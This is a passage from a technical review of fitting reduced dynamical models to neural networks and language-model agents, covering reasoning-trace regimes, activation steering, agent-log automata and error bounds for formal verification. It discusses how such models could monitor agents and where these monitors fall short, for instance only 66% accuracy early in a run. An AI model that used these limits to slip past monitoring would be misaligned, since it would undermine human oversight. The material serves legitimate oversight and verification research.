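Here δ is the deviation from the unperturbed vector and u is the size of the push. Unlike Kayal and Dashti's matrix, A(ℓ) differs for every layer and prompt, and it is computed from the network's derivatives instead of fitted by regression. Nettasinghe and Joseph reduced δ to 32 coordinates. The first is the labelled score, and they chose the other 31 to cover the directions into which a push spreads.

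The reduced model predicts how much a push at each layer changes the score at the last layer. The researchers tested it by making such pushes in the full network, on prompts they had not used to build the model. Averaged over ten tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.68 in GPT-2, 0.74 in GPT-2-medium and 0.997 in GPT-2-large. They also used the model to decide how to spread a push over several layers. Pushing equally at every layer, the usual alternative, often needed two to five times as much total energy (the sum of the squared pushes) to change the score by the same amount.

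These results come from interventions in the running network, so they are more convincing than a good fit to recordings. But in any smooth network, however nonlinear, the full set of derivatives predicts the effect of a small enough push almost exactly. The near-perfect correlation therefore shows that 32 directions are enough to predict the push's effect, but it doesn't show that the layers are linear. Correlation also ignores scale. Predictions that were all twice the true size would still have a correlation of 1, but a verifier needs the actual sizes.

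A verifier could process a rule such as "the toxicity score at the last layer stays below 2". But no proof about the matrices can establish that the score measures toxicity in an unfamiliar text, because that depends on the labelled examples. The matrices are also accurate only near one prompt, as Nettasinghe and Joseph emphasize. Each generated token creates a new prompt that needs new matrices, so a guarantee for an agent would have to cover every prompt it could reach.

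## Regimes in reasoning traces and the state of a language-model agent

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the text often passes through phases such as planning, calculating and checking. If the activations follow a different law in each phase, a single matrix has to average those laws. A *switching linear model* gives each phase its own. At sentence t the model is in one of K regimes, and the current regime s determines how the reduced activation vector z moves:

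z(t+1) = A_s z(t) + b_s + noise

The regime changes at random, and a transition matrix T gives the probability T_ij that regime j follows regime i.

The recordings do not label the regimes, so researchers estimate regimes, laws and transition probabilities together. The usual method, expectation-maximization, has four steps.

1. Guess the laws and the transition probabilities.
2. For each sentence, compute the probability that each regime was active. A regime scores highly if its law predicts the recorded move well and if it fits with the likely regimes before and after.
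3. Refit each law by least squares, weighting every move by the probability of that regime. Re-estimate T_ij from the expected number of moves from i to j.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Researchers usually choose K by fitting several values and comparing them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. With 40 coordinates, each regime's law and noise have 2,460 parameters.

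As a one-variable example of switching, suppose z′ = 0.5z + 1 in one regime and z′ = 0.5z − 1 in the other, and each regime continues with probability 0.9 at each step. The variable z spends most of its time near 2 or −2. A single linear regression gives z′ ≈ 0.93z, a slow decay to zero, which is wrong about both regimes but still accounts for 86% of the variance. If we know the active regime, we can predict z′ exactly. From the past alone, we cannot know whether the regime is about to change, so the best forecast accounts for only 88% of the variance. A score that uses regimes inferred from the complete trace, including the state to be predicted, can therefore greatly overstate how well the model forecasts.

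### Four regimes in half the variance

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence from eight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 9,800 traces with 40,000 moves between sentences and left out the smallest moves. They kept the 40 directions with the most variance, which together account for about half of the total.

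A single linear law had an R² of 0.51, and its errors fell into several clusters. Information criteria suggested four regimes. On held-out traces, the switching model had an R² of 0.68 in the main text and 0.74 in a comparison of variants, where a one-regime model in the same 40 directions had 0.58. Some of the gain may come from using later states to infer the current regime. Carson and Reisizadeh define the regime probabilities using states up to the current one, but the algorithm they name normally uses later states too.

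The laws carried over better to new tasks than to new models. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B on arithmetic problems scored 0.73 on that task and 0.65 on general-knowledge questions with the same network. On Mistral-7B, it scored 0.48 on arithmetic and 0.37 on general knowledge. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes correspond to activities such as breaking a problem down or combining results into an answer, but these names are interpretations.

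The regimes in their second experiment have a clearer meaning. They inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two models and measured, over about 50 sentences, how much probability the model gave to the false claim. This probability usually ended near 0 or 1. A switching model with three regimes (rejecting, undecided and accepting) correctly predicted whether the model would end up accepting the claim in 88% of traces for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. A small recurrent network was correct in 68% and 65%. A verifier could at least process a rule such as "never enter the accepting regime", but the 40 coordinates and the regime are not a full state, because the language model also retrieves earlier text from its cache.

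### Does reasoning training make regimes last longer?

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four base models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with versions trained for reasoning. The models answered questions from three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP) and one broader benchmark (MMLU-Pro). The researchers compressed each sentence's activations with CEBRA, an encoder trained to give neighboring sentences of a trace similar vectors and other sentences different ones. They then fitted a switching model and used BIC to choose the number of regimes.

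The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, with the base model first. The effective number of regimes counts each rarely used regime as less than one. Persistence is the share of moves in which the regime stays the same. The last column measures how far the transition probabilities are from uniform.

| Pair | Effective number of regimes | Persistence | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
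| Llama, 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen and QwQ, 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence rose clearly only in the Llama pair and modestly in the 32B pair. In the other two pairs it hardly changed, while the number of regimes roughly doubled. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge this and stress the last column, which rose in all four pairs. But that column adds little information to the other two columns. If staying in the same regime is the only transition more likely than chance, the distance in the last column equals persistence minus 1/K. This formula reproduces all eight distances to within 0.02 when K is the effective number of regimes.

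When the researchers fixed the number of regimes at five, persistence was higher for the reasoning model in all 12 combinations of the three smaller pairs and the four benchmarks. This comparison may be unfair to the base models. The researchers also prove that fitting too many regimes can split a real regime into copies, which lowers the measured persistence without changing the fit. For example, a regime that continues with probability 0.8 appears to continue with probability 0.4 if each step is assigned at random to one of two copies. BIC selected about three regimes for the two smaller Qwen base models, so using five could have this effect. The Llama pair is better evidence because its number of regimes barely changed. Yet when the researchers trained a Llama base model themselves on 100,000 reasoning traces, its persistence fell.

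They also ran several controls:

- **Correct answers only.** On GSM8K problems that both models of a pair solved, regimes lasted 4.7 sentences instead of 2.2 in the 1.5B pair and 8.7 instead of 2.9 in the 14B pair. This test also used five regimes.
- **Shuffled sentences.** Putting each trace's sentences in random order cut the average duration in the 14B reasoning model from 8.0 sentences to 3.0 on GSM8K. The gap between reasoning and base models shrank or reversed in all 12 settings.
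- **Random pairs for the encoder.** CEBRA's training favors slow change, so they retrained it with pairs of non-adjacent sentences. The reasoning models still had higher persistence in all 12 settings, though in one case only by 0.01.

The shuffling test shows that the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning, not just on where the activations lie. None of these controls matched the traces for length, which limits how long a regime can last.

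The regimes improved one-step prediction only slightly, raising R² by 0.04 to 0.12 over a single linear law on GSM8K and MATH-500. The increase was larger for the base model in all six comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training creates a richer set of regimes. Hindsight may also account for some of the improvement, since the method infers regimes from whole traces. It cannot explain all of it, because shuffled traces allow the same hindsight, and on those the switching model did worse than the single law.

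Some regimes matched recognizable activities. Another language model labelled each sentence by its role. In the 1.5B reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work.

### Swapping labels and pushing activations

Harrasse and colleagues describe two of their tests as causal interventions, but only one changes what the network does. In the other, the state-swap test, they kept the fitted laws but shuffled which law belonged to which regime. Prediction became much worse, especially in later layers. This shows that the laws differ from each other, but not that the network uses them, because the swap changes only the fitted model. Any set of distinct laws, each fitted to its own group of moves, would probably predict worse after the same shuffle.

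The transplantation test does intervene on the network. While a base model was writing, the researchers read its activations every 20 tokens and found the nearest regime of the reasoning model. They looked up the most likely next regime, then pushed the residual stream in the direction associated with that regime in the fitted laws. The test used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes, the 1.5B model solved 60% of the 50 GSM8K problems at least once in eight attempts, and the Llama model solved 46% of 30. The lowest figure across the six settings was 22%.

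They compared these results with an unsteered score of zero, but that score was zero only because of how they selected the problems. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight new attempts. A fair baseline needs new attempts without pushes and new attempts with equally large pushes in random directions.

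It is also unclear what the pushes transfer. Because the reasoning models usually stay in the same regime, most pushes toward the most likely next regime reinforce the current one. The pushes also act on the final layer, where they can affect little beyond the choice of the next token.

A third application uses the activations to decide which attempts to continue. The researchers first estimated which regimes tend to precede wrong answers. Their method, PrefixGuard, starts four attempts at a problem, stops each at a quarter of the token budget and continues only the one with the best score. The score combines time spent in failure-prone regimes with three other measures. PrefixGuard then generates further attempts and selects a final answer.

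It was more accurate than self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, in 11 of 12 settings. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came from a set of 21 problems on which self-consistency's accuracy varied by more than 20 points between runs. Several other gains were also smaller than the variation between runs. The result is promising for monitoring, but the score combines several signals, so we can't tell how much the regimes contributed.

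### When a tiny change alters the whole trace

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tested how sensitive reasoning traces are to small disturbances. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model the same prompt many times, each time adding a tiny random vector to the embeddings that represent the prompt's tokens. The model always chose the most likely next token, so nothing else was random.

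About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first the disturbed runs produced identical text, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Eventually two tokens were almost equally likely, and the disturbance changed which one was chosen. Once the different token entered the context, the runs quickly diverged.

In textbook chaos, a small difference grows smoothly and exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. Jaca and colleagues could not estimate a reliable exponent because the difference grew in jumps. Their results are therefore stronger evidence of sensitivity than of chaos in the strict sense. The results come from one small model, although measurements of how disturbances pass through the layers were similar in a second model.

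When the model could attend only to a very short window of preceding text, the runs split almost at once. With a long window they split later. With windows of intermediate length they never split, because the disturbed prompt left the window while the texts were still identical. An agent that rereads its instructions every turn would not have this protection.

Sensitivity of either kind limits long-range prediction. If an error doubles every five sentences, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 50 sentences, and a model a thousand times more accurate extends this by only another 50 sentences. If the split comes from near ties between tokens, and one token in 500, say, is close enough for the model's error to change it, only about 14% of predictions still match the actual text after 1,000 tokens. A sound reachability calculation would have to follow both tokens at every such tie, so the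 number of branches would grow very quickly.

Coarser predictions can still be accurate. Two traces with different wording may reach the same answer, and Carson and Reisizadeh could often predict whether a model would accept a false claim without predicting its sentences. But a switching model's forecasts depend less on the starting regime the further ahead they look. In the reasoning models that Harrasse and colleagues fitted, the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix averaged between 0.88 and 0.93. At those values, the current regime's influence on the forecast falls to a tenth of its initial size within about 18 to 32 sentences. After that, the switching model can predict little more than how often each regime occurs.

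Some experimental models reason without writing tokens, by feeding a hidden vector back as the next input. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied two such methods in GPT-2-small, over six steps each. They describe CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system. Their "Lyapunov sensitivity" is the logarithm of the ratio between one step's length and that of the previous step, which does not measure sensitivity. In the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, for example, the steps grow, but a copy that starts 0.1 higher and takes the same steps stays 0.1 away. They also added noise to the inputs, which is the more direct test. Six steps are too few to establish an attractor.

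### Agents seen through their outputs

Studies of the dynamics of language-model agents often use only what the agent writes or does. In the simplest agent loop, the model's output becomes its next input. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two such loops for 50 rounds, starting from the same sentence about music. One prompt asked an 8-billion-parameter model to make the sentence slightly more fluent, and the other asked it to summarize the text and negate its main idea. Tacheny used a separate embedding model to measure how similar successive sentences were in meaning.

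The rewriting loop stabilized, with similarities of 0.82 to 0.95 between successive sentences. In the negation loop, similarities varied, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the search found no stable clusters. Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines whether a loop converges. This is plausible, but one starting sentence is weak evidence. The search also requires successive sentences to be similar, so it would miss a loop that alternates between two opposite statements, which is a natural result of repeated negation. So far the method has classified these two loops.

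Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, looked for a law governing an agent's moves between states, again from outputs alone. *Detailed balance* means that, in the long run, the agent moves from f to g as often as from g to f:

π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g)

Here π(f) is the share of time spent in state f. If this condition holds for every pair of states, one can assign each state a number, called its potential, and the potentials determine the ratio of the forward and backward transition probabilities. This would reduce a large table of transitions to one number per state.

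In one test, GPT-5 Nano received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and had to produce another such word. About 20,000 attempts gave 645 different words. For 140 groups of three words, the researchers could compare the probabilities of going round the group in each direction, and the two agreed within measurement error. In a second test, an agent proposed formulas to fit data and made 50,228 moves between 7,484 formulas. The potentials predicted the ratios of forward to backward probabilities with a correlation of 0.92.

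Song and colleagues infer that language models learn something like a potential instead of rules and strategies, but the evidence does not support so broad a conclusion. A model that ignored its input and drew every word from the same distribution would satisfy detailed balance exactly. The three-word test also requires moves in both directions, so it leaves out one-way moves, where detailed balance is most likely to fail. Song and colleagues propose using the potentials to adjust how widely an agent explores. Detailed balance looks doubtful for agents that use tools, because a programmer's routine of searching, editing and running code cycles mostly in one direction.

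*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) finds this routine in the logs of coding agents. It covers 12 collections of logs from agents that write code, browse websites, operate computers or serve customers. Fixed rules turn each message into a symbol, usually the name of the tool called. The method arranges the symbol sequences in a tree and merges equivalent states, which reduces 59,510 states to 25 for one coding agent. The final machines have 7 to 43 states and accept at least 99.7% of the behavior in logs not used to build them.

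The reduction is less remarkable than it looks because in all 12 cases the number of states is one more than the number of symbols. Each machine has a starting state and one state per action, so it records only the last action. It can show whether an agent ever submits code directly after editing it, but not whether the agent ran the tests two steps earlier or whether they passed.

The machines have still been useful in four ways:

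- **Predicting the next action.** Knowing the state cuts the average uncertainty from 2.44 bits to 0.93.
- **Advising a language model.** When a model had to choose the next action in retail customer service, a short list of likely actions raised its accuracy from 28% to 65%. Giving it the whole machine raised accuracy only to 52%.
- **Recognizing failed runs.** A classifier that used statistics for each state gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one up to 94% of the time. For the coding agent, the best clue was whether the run ever reached the submit action, which is known only late.
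- **Monitoring runs in progress.** After a quarter of a run, the corresponding figure was 66%, where guessing gives 50%.

Whether a machine accepts a run gives almost no information about whether the run succeeded, because failed runs use the same actions in permitted orders. A proof about the machine could therefore show that certain action sequences are impossible in it, but the missing transitions may just be ones the agent has not yet made.

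### What an agent carries from one turn to the next

Harrasse and colleagues do not claim that their regimes exist in models that use tools or plan over long periods. Such an agent has a larger state, because information that affects its next action can be outside the network and its context. Song and colleagues define the state as everything an agent retains between steps, which can include summaries, code, files and tool results.

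When an agent uses a tool, the state of the system also includes the state of whatever the tool acts on. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up a booking, and the customer cancels it by phone before the agent's next call. The agent's context has not changed, but the same call now returns a different result. A model of the activations would have to treat that result as an outside input, and a proof about the agent would need a model of the booking system.

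A memory file lets an agent recover information that is no longer in its context. An agent may write down a password at turn 5, lose that part of the conversation when the context is shortened, and read the file at turn 500. The activations at turn 499 need not contain any trace of the password, so no regime model fitted to them could predict what happens next. One kilobyte of text has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible values, so a verifier has to replace the file with a few facts about it, such as whether it contains a password.

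With several agents, each one's output becomes part of another's input, and a joint model needs a state for every combination of the agents' states. Even if the 25-state machine completely described a coding agent, ten such agents would have about 95 trillion joint states, before counting shared files and unread messages.

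## Testing whether the recovered variables are the ones the network uses

Three tests, each harder to pass than the one before, can expose a model that predicts well from variables the network never uses:

- **Closure.** The variables and the inputs predict the variables' next values, and adding the discarded activations does not improve the prediction.
- **Stability.** Fits to other recordings, or from other random starts, find the same variables, apart from harmless changes of coordinates.
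- **Intervention.** Changing a variable inside the running network changes its behavior as the model predicts.

### What a dropped variable leaves behind

Consider a system with two variables:

x₁(k+1) = 0.5 x₁(k) + 0.4 x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.1 x₁(k) + 0.8 x₂(k)

Suppose we keep x₁ and discard x₂. If x₁ is 1 now, its next value is 0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 0.9 when x₂ = 1, so no rule for x₁ alone can be right in both cases. Applying the second equation repeatedly expresses x₂ through earlier values of x₁, which gives

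x₁(k+1) = 0.5 x₁(k) + 0.04 [x₁(k−1) + 0.8 x₁(k−2) + … + 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ x₁(0)] + 0.4 · 0.8ᵏ x₂(0)

The next value now depends on the present value, the whole past and the hidden variable's initial value. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (Wang, Benner and Heiland, 2026) derives the same three dependencies for any linear system in continuous time.

The weights on the past are small, but leaving them out has a large effect. Starting from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true value of x₁ after ten steps is 0.070, while the rule x₁(k+1) = 0.5 x₁(k) gives 0.001. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) notes that even a very small memory term can be necessary for an accurate simulation.

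Keeping the previous value of x₁ as a second variable solves the problem, because x₁(k+1) = 1.3 x₁(k) − 0.36 x₁(k−1) holds exactly. Replacing x₁ with the combination p = x₁ + 4x₂ also works, because p(k+1) = 0.9 p(k) holds without needing earlier values. Failing the closure test therefore shows that one particular choice of variables is incomplete, and a different choice with the same number of variables may pass.

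To test a trained network, one predicts each variable's next value from the kept variables and the inputs, then adds the discarded directions or earlier values and predicts again. If the error on new runs clearly falls, the kept variables are missing relevant information. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the network uses the variables, because a count of the steps since the start of an episode predicts its own future perfectly whether or not the network uses it.

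### Accurate gates with the wrong law

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a nerve cell fires using the voltage V across its membrane and three hidden variables, the gates n, m and h, which control the flow of sodium and potassium. Each gate x moves towards a target that depends on the voltage:

dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V)

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, trained models on simulated currents and voltages, but not the gates. They then fitted a map from each model's internal state and the voltage to the gates, and calculated how fast each gate would change if it followed the model's internal dynamics.

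When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the map recovered the fast gate m with an R² above 0.99, but at the same points the implied rates of change had an average R² of only 0.11 to 0.30, depending on the number of internal variables. The models add little to the score for m, since the voltage alone predicts m with an R² of 0.976. The rates are also far more sensitive to error. When τ is 0.05 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in m changes the rate by 0.2 per millisecond, which is large for a variable that stays between 0 and 1.

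The recovered gate also failed the closure test. In Hodgkin and Huxley's equation, m and V completely determine how fast m changes. In the trained models, adding the other internal coordinates raised the R² for predicting that rate by about 0.15.

As a control, Zang and colleagues expressed the true gates in different but equivalent coordinates. These scored 0.97 or more on the rates, so the test can detect the right dynamics. Three other kinds of network showed the same gap, and the best of them scored about 0.41. The conclusion covers only the models and maps they tried, so a better map might still exist. But a probe with an R² of 0.99 would normally count as a success, and here it gave little information about the law the models followed. Similarly, the orbit-predicting transformer made accurate forecasts but showed no sign of Newton's law.

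### What changes from one fit to the next

In the two-variable example, let q = x₁ − x₂. The system then becomes

p(k+1) = 0.9 p(k)

q(k+1) = 0.4 q(k)

These equations make exactly the same predictions as the original pair, even though x₁ and x₂ influence each other and p and q do not. As with Koopman autoencoders, any invertible change of coordinates gives an equally good model, so two fits can look different but make the same predictions.

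| Property | Does it survive a smooth, invertible change of coordinates? |
|---|---|
| Number of state variables | Yes |
| Eigenvalues of a linear law, or of a nonlinear law linearized at a fixed point | Yes |
| Number of attractors, and whether each is a point or a cycle | Yes |
| What each variable stands for | No |
| Sparsity, and which variable influences which | No |
| Distances and angles between states | No, except under rotations and reflections |

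A fair stability test first finds the change of coordinates that best aligns two fits, then compares the properties that shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates. It should also use new kinds of data. In the Hodgkin-Huxley study, models with three internal variables recovered the gates with an average R² of 0.995 on familiar types of stimulus and 0.38 on unfamiliar ones. With six variables, the average R² on unfamiliar types was 0.84.

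Interventions can remove much of the ambiguity. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, study systems whose hidden variables receive random Gaussian noise at every step. Under some further conditions, they prove that observation alone determines the variables up to an invertible linear mixture and a shift. An intervention that overrides a variable cuts it off from its own past. If, for every pair of variables, some intervention overrides one but not the other, only the order, scale and zero point of the variables remain undetermined.

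The two-variable system shows why this works. Overriding x₁ disturbs both p and q, since both contain it. A single variable loses its dependence on the past only when the description gives x₁ its own coordinate. However, most trained networks add no random noise to their memory, so the theorem can guide the analysis of them but doesn't guarantee the result.

Tolle and colleagues also simulated a system with two stable states and varied the number of interventions in the training data from none to about 600. The accuracy of the recovered variables rose from near chance to near perfect. The model reconstructed the recorded activity about equally well throughout, so reconstruction quality did not reveal when the variables were wrong. Long rollouts from a single starting state were a much more reliable test of the variables. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) also warns that good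 reconstruction can be an unreliable sign of correct dynamics.

### Attractors that the network does not have

Fitted models can agree with each other and all be wrong in the same way. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by fitting "student" models to some of the units in simulated "teacher" networks.

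Two of the teachers kept a running total of an incoming signal. One was a line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity sustains itself. The other was a chain, which passes the signal from one pattern to the next. Each pattern in the chain fades quickly, but the signal survives until it reaches the end. Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units and fitted a linear model with five variables to each teacher. Both models matched the recordings closely, and in both models the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The usual criterion therefore classifies both teachers as line attractors, which is wrong for the chain.

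The student makes this mistake because it is too small to copy the chain. Five variables in a row can hold a signal only briefly, so the student needs an eigenvalue close to 1 to hold it longer. Qian and colleagues proved that, as the unrecorded part of the chain grows, the student approaches a short chain with one extra connection, from the recorded unit nearest the unrecorded part back to itself.

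Unlike the line attractor, the chain has *non-normal* connectivity. In a normal network, whose weight matrix B satisfies BBᵀ = BᵀB, each pattern of activity fades independently of the others. Non-normal connectivity lets one pattern feed another, so activity can last much longer than you would predict from the eigenvalues. Qian and colleagues proved that when a noise-driven linear teacher has normal connectivity, recording only some of its units never makes the student's memory longer than the teacher's.

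A small non-normal system shows the error in numbers:

x₁(k+1) = 0.5 x₁(k) + 5 x₂(k) + noise

x₂(k+1) = 0.5 x₂(k) + noise

Both eigenvalues are 0.5. If the two noise sources are independent and equally strong, fitting x₁ alone gives x₁(k+1) ≈ 0.79 x₁(k), even with unlimited data. The fitted memory is three times too long because a large x₁ usually comes with a large x₂, which keeps pushing x₁ up. We can detect the mistake by raising x₁ by 1 and leaving x₂ alone. After five steps, 3% of the change remains, but the fitted model predicts 32%.

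In nonlinear networks, the students acquired stable points and limit cycles that their teachers lacked. Qian and colleagues found false cycles with four different fitting methods, so agreement between methods does not rule them out. Fits are also an unreliable measure of how non-normal a system is. *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (2026) found that they underestimate non-normality when they include few units and overestimate it when they include an intermediate number.

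Partial recording does not always do such damage. In *CORNN* (2023), a model fitted to only some of the units correctly predicted how those units would respond to a new disturbance, even though the model's connections were wrong.

Researchers can avoid this mistake in artificial networks by recording every unit, but most of the methods in earlier sections then discard some directions. A common rule keeps the fewest variables that explain a set share of the variance. Qian and colleagues note that this rule would keep at most two variables for either of their integrating networks and so could cause the same error. In the small system above, x₁ accounts for 98% of the variance, so the rule would discard x₂, even though x₂ drives x₁. Nothing in ordinary training makes a weight matrix normal, so the same error can occur when studying agents.

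The advantage of an artificial network is that researchers can add the discarded directions back to test closure, compute the linearization from the weights, or perturb any unit and record the response. Knowing the wiring also helps. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested models on a simulated zebrafish. An unconstrained model replaced sensory input with connections inside one group of cells, while a model given a map of which sensory connections exist, but not their strengths, recovered the correct connections.

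### Changing a variable in the running network

An intervention test needs a control in which the researcher makes an equally large change in a random direction. (Harrasse and colleagues' transplantation of reasoning regimes lacked this control.)

The direction used to read a variable is generally not the direction that changes only that variable. In the first example, p = x₁ + 4x₂, so a probe for p has weights 1 and 4. Raising p by 1 without changing q means adding 0.2 to both x₁ and x₂. Adding 1 to x₁ also raises p by 1, but it raises q as well, and the next value of x₁ then rises by 0.5 instead of 0.18. The result of an intervention depends on what stays fixed, so an intervention tests a whole set of coordinates. A large push can also take the network into states it never reaches on its own, where a failed prediction is weak evidence about normal operation.

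### Agents trained on a known hidden state

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) built tasks in which the correct state variable is known. Each task is a finite-state machine that the agent cannot see. At every step, a symbol moves the machine to its next state. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the symbol is random on the rest. The agent sees all the symbols and earns a reward only if the machine finishes in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the machine accepts sequences with an even number of 1s.

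Because the machine is known, Allchin could calculate the best possible success rate and compare the agent's reward with it. Allchin also used a linear probe to predict the machine's state from the agent's activations. A probe failed if it achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. The agents were small recurrent networks trained with PPO. When Allchin trained networks of the same kind to report the state, they learned to do so almost perfectly, so the agents had enough capacity.

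*Permutation automata* were especially hard. In these machines, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so reading a symbol never erases information about the previous state. Parity is an example, since a 1 swaps odd and even and a 0 changes nothing. A machine that stores only the latest symbol is not a permutation automaton, because each new symbol overwrites the last. The probe failed for 86 of 103 random permutation automata and for 20 of 50 other machines.

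A likely reason is that the reward carries almost no information about early moves. In the parity task, a single random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Allchin proved a limit on how much the agent can learn from the reward about an early move, and for parity this limit halves with every later step. The proof assumes that the agent does not yet react to later symbols, so at best it applies to the start of training.

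Combining the probe results with the rewards gives the following counts:

| | Probe finds the state | Probe does not find the state |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at least 85% of the best possible | 26 machines | 2 machines |
| Lower reward | 21 machines | 104 machines |

Most agents without the state did poorly at the task. The probe found the state for 26 of the 28 machines where agents did well. For the 21 machines in the lower left, the agents held the state but still earned less.

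Allchin also ran intervention tests. In seven agents trained with an extra prediction task, changing the decoded state switched the action to the predicted one in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with at most 21% for random changes of the same size. In agents trained on reward alone to make a sequence end in 101, the state was easy to decode, but in two of five training runs, changing it had no more effect than a random change. Those two agents may not use the state, or they may use it through a direction other than the one Allchin changed.

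A smaller set of experiments applied the method to Qwen2.5 language models, which received each step as tool output and had to act without writing out any reasoning. No agent earned a high reward while the probe was at chance. This is weak evidence that language-model agents always hold the state, because a probe could already decode part of it before training. For a five-state counter, where chance is 20%, a probe on the untrained 3-billion-parameter model was 61% accurate after sequences of 8 symbols but close to chance after 24. Fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to report the state also worked much worse on longer sequences, and larger models did no better.

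In one training run, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from 100% to 46% over 15 updates, while the agent's reward fell from 96% to 86% of the best possible. A surrogate built on the earlier version's coordinates might not describe the later one, even though the two perform similarly.

### When there is no such variable to find

A competent agent only needs to remember what affects its choice of action. In the parity task, it can make the count even on each of its own turns, so it has to remember only the symbols since its last turn. On the agent's own runs, those recent symbols determine the parity, so a probe can appear to find a running count. If random moves replace the agent's moves, the recent symbols no longer determine the parity and the probe should fail. As a similar check, Allchin ran the probes on random play, and ten more machines failed.

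A more extreme case is the Pong agent that could win with a fixed sequence of moves, without tracking the ball. Even a perfect method could fail to find the ball's position in such an agent's memory. If it did find the position, that variable might still have no effect on what the agent does. A rule about the ball would then have to refer to the game itself.

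## From a fitted model to a guarantee about the agent

Suppose the pole-balancer's 16 memory numbers reduced to two and the reduced model passed every test. A verifier might then prove that the model keeps the pole's angle within 0.15 radians for 200 steps from every starting state in a small range. The proof would cover only the fitted equations. The network and the real pole could still behave differently, so applying the result to the agent requires further premises.

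### Three objects of proof

| The proof is about | What it covers | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate | Every run of the fitted equations from the declared starts | None, if the verifier computes correctly |
| The network | Every output of the trained network for the declared inputs and memory states | A bound on the gap between surrogate and network at each of these inputs and memory states, unless the verifier works on the network itself |
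| The agent in its environment | Every run of the real closed loop from the declared starts | A bound on how far the real environment, sensors and motors depart from their models |

If researchers fit one model to the whole closed loop from outside, the last two gaps merge into one that is harder to bound. They can compute the network's output for any input, but they can observe the real pole only in states it reaches.

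A specification can leave room for such gaps. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, which gives each run a robustness score that measures how far the run is from breaking the rule. If the rule limits the angle to 0.15 radians and the surrogate's angle never exceeds 0.12, the surrogate has a margin of 0.03 radians. The real angle then also stays within the limit, provided that the two angles never differ by more than this margin.

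### How a one-step error grows

To bound that difference, let x(k) be the true state at step k, x̂(k) the surrogate's state from the same start, and d(k) the distance between them. Assume two things about a region of states:

- From any state in the region, one step of the surrogate ends within a distance e of one true step.
- One step of the surrogate multiplies the distance between any two states in the region by at most L.

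Each step then adds an error of at most e, and it stretches the existing distance to at most L·d(k):

d(k+1) ≤ e + L·d(k)

Since d(0) = 0, we get d(1) ≤ e, then d(2) ≤ e + Le, and after T steps

d(T) ≤ e(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the sum is eT. With e = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is about 11.6 for L = 1.1, 0.5 for L = 1 and just under 0.1 for L = 0.9. When L is below 1, the bound never exceeds e/(1 − L), however long the agent runs. With L = 1.1 and the same e, the bound reaches 19 million after 200 steps.

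We cannot use the largest eigenvalue as L. Both eigenvalues of the earlier non-normal system x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 5x₂, x₂′ = 0.5x₂ are 0.5, but one step can multiply a distance by up to 5.05. With L = 5.05 and e = 0.01, the formula gives a bound above 10³² after 50 steps. For a linear surrogate, we can instead add up the largest factors by which distances can grow over zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, then multiply the sum by e. This gives a bound of 0.21 here.

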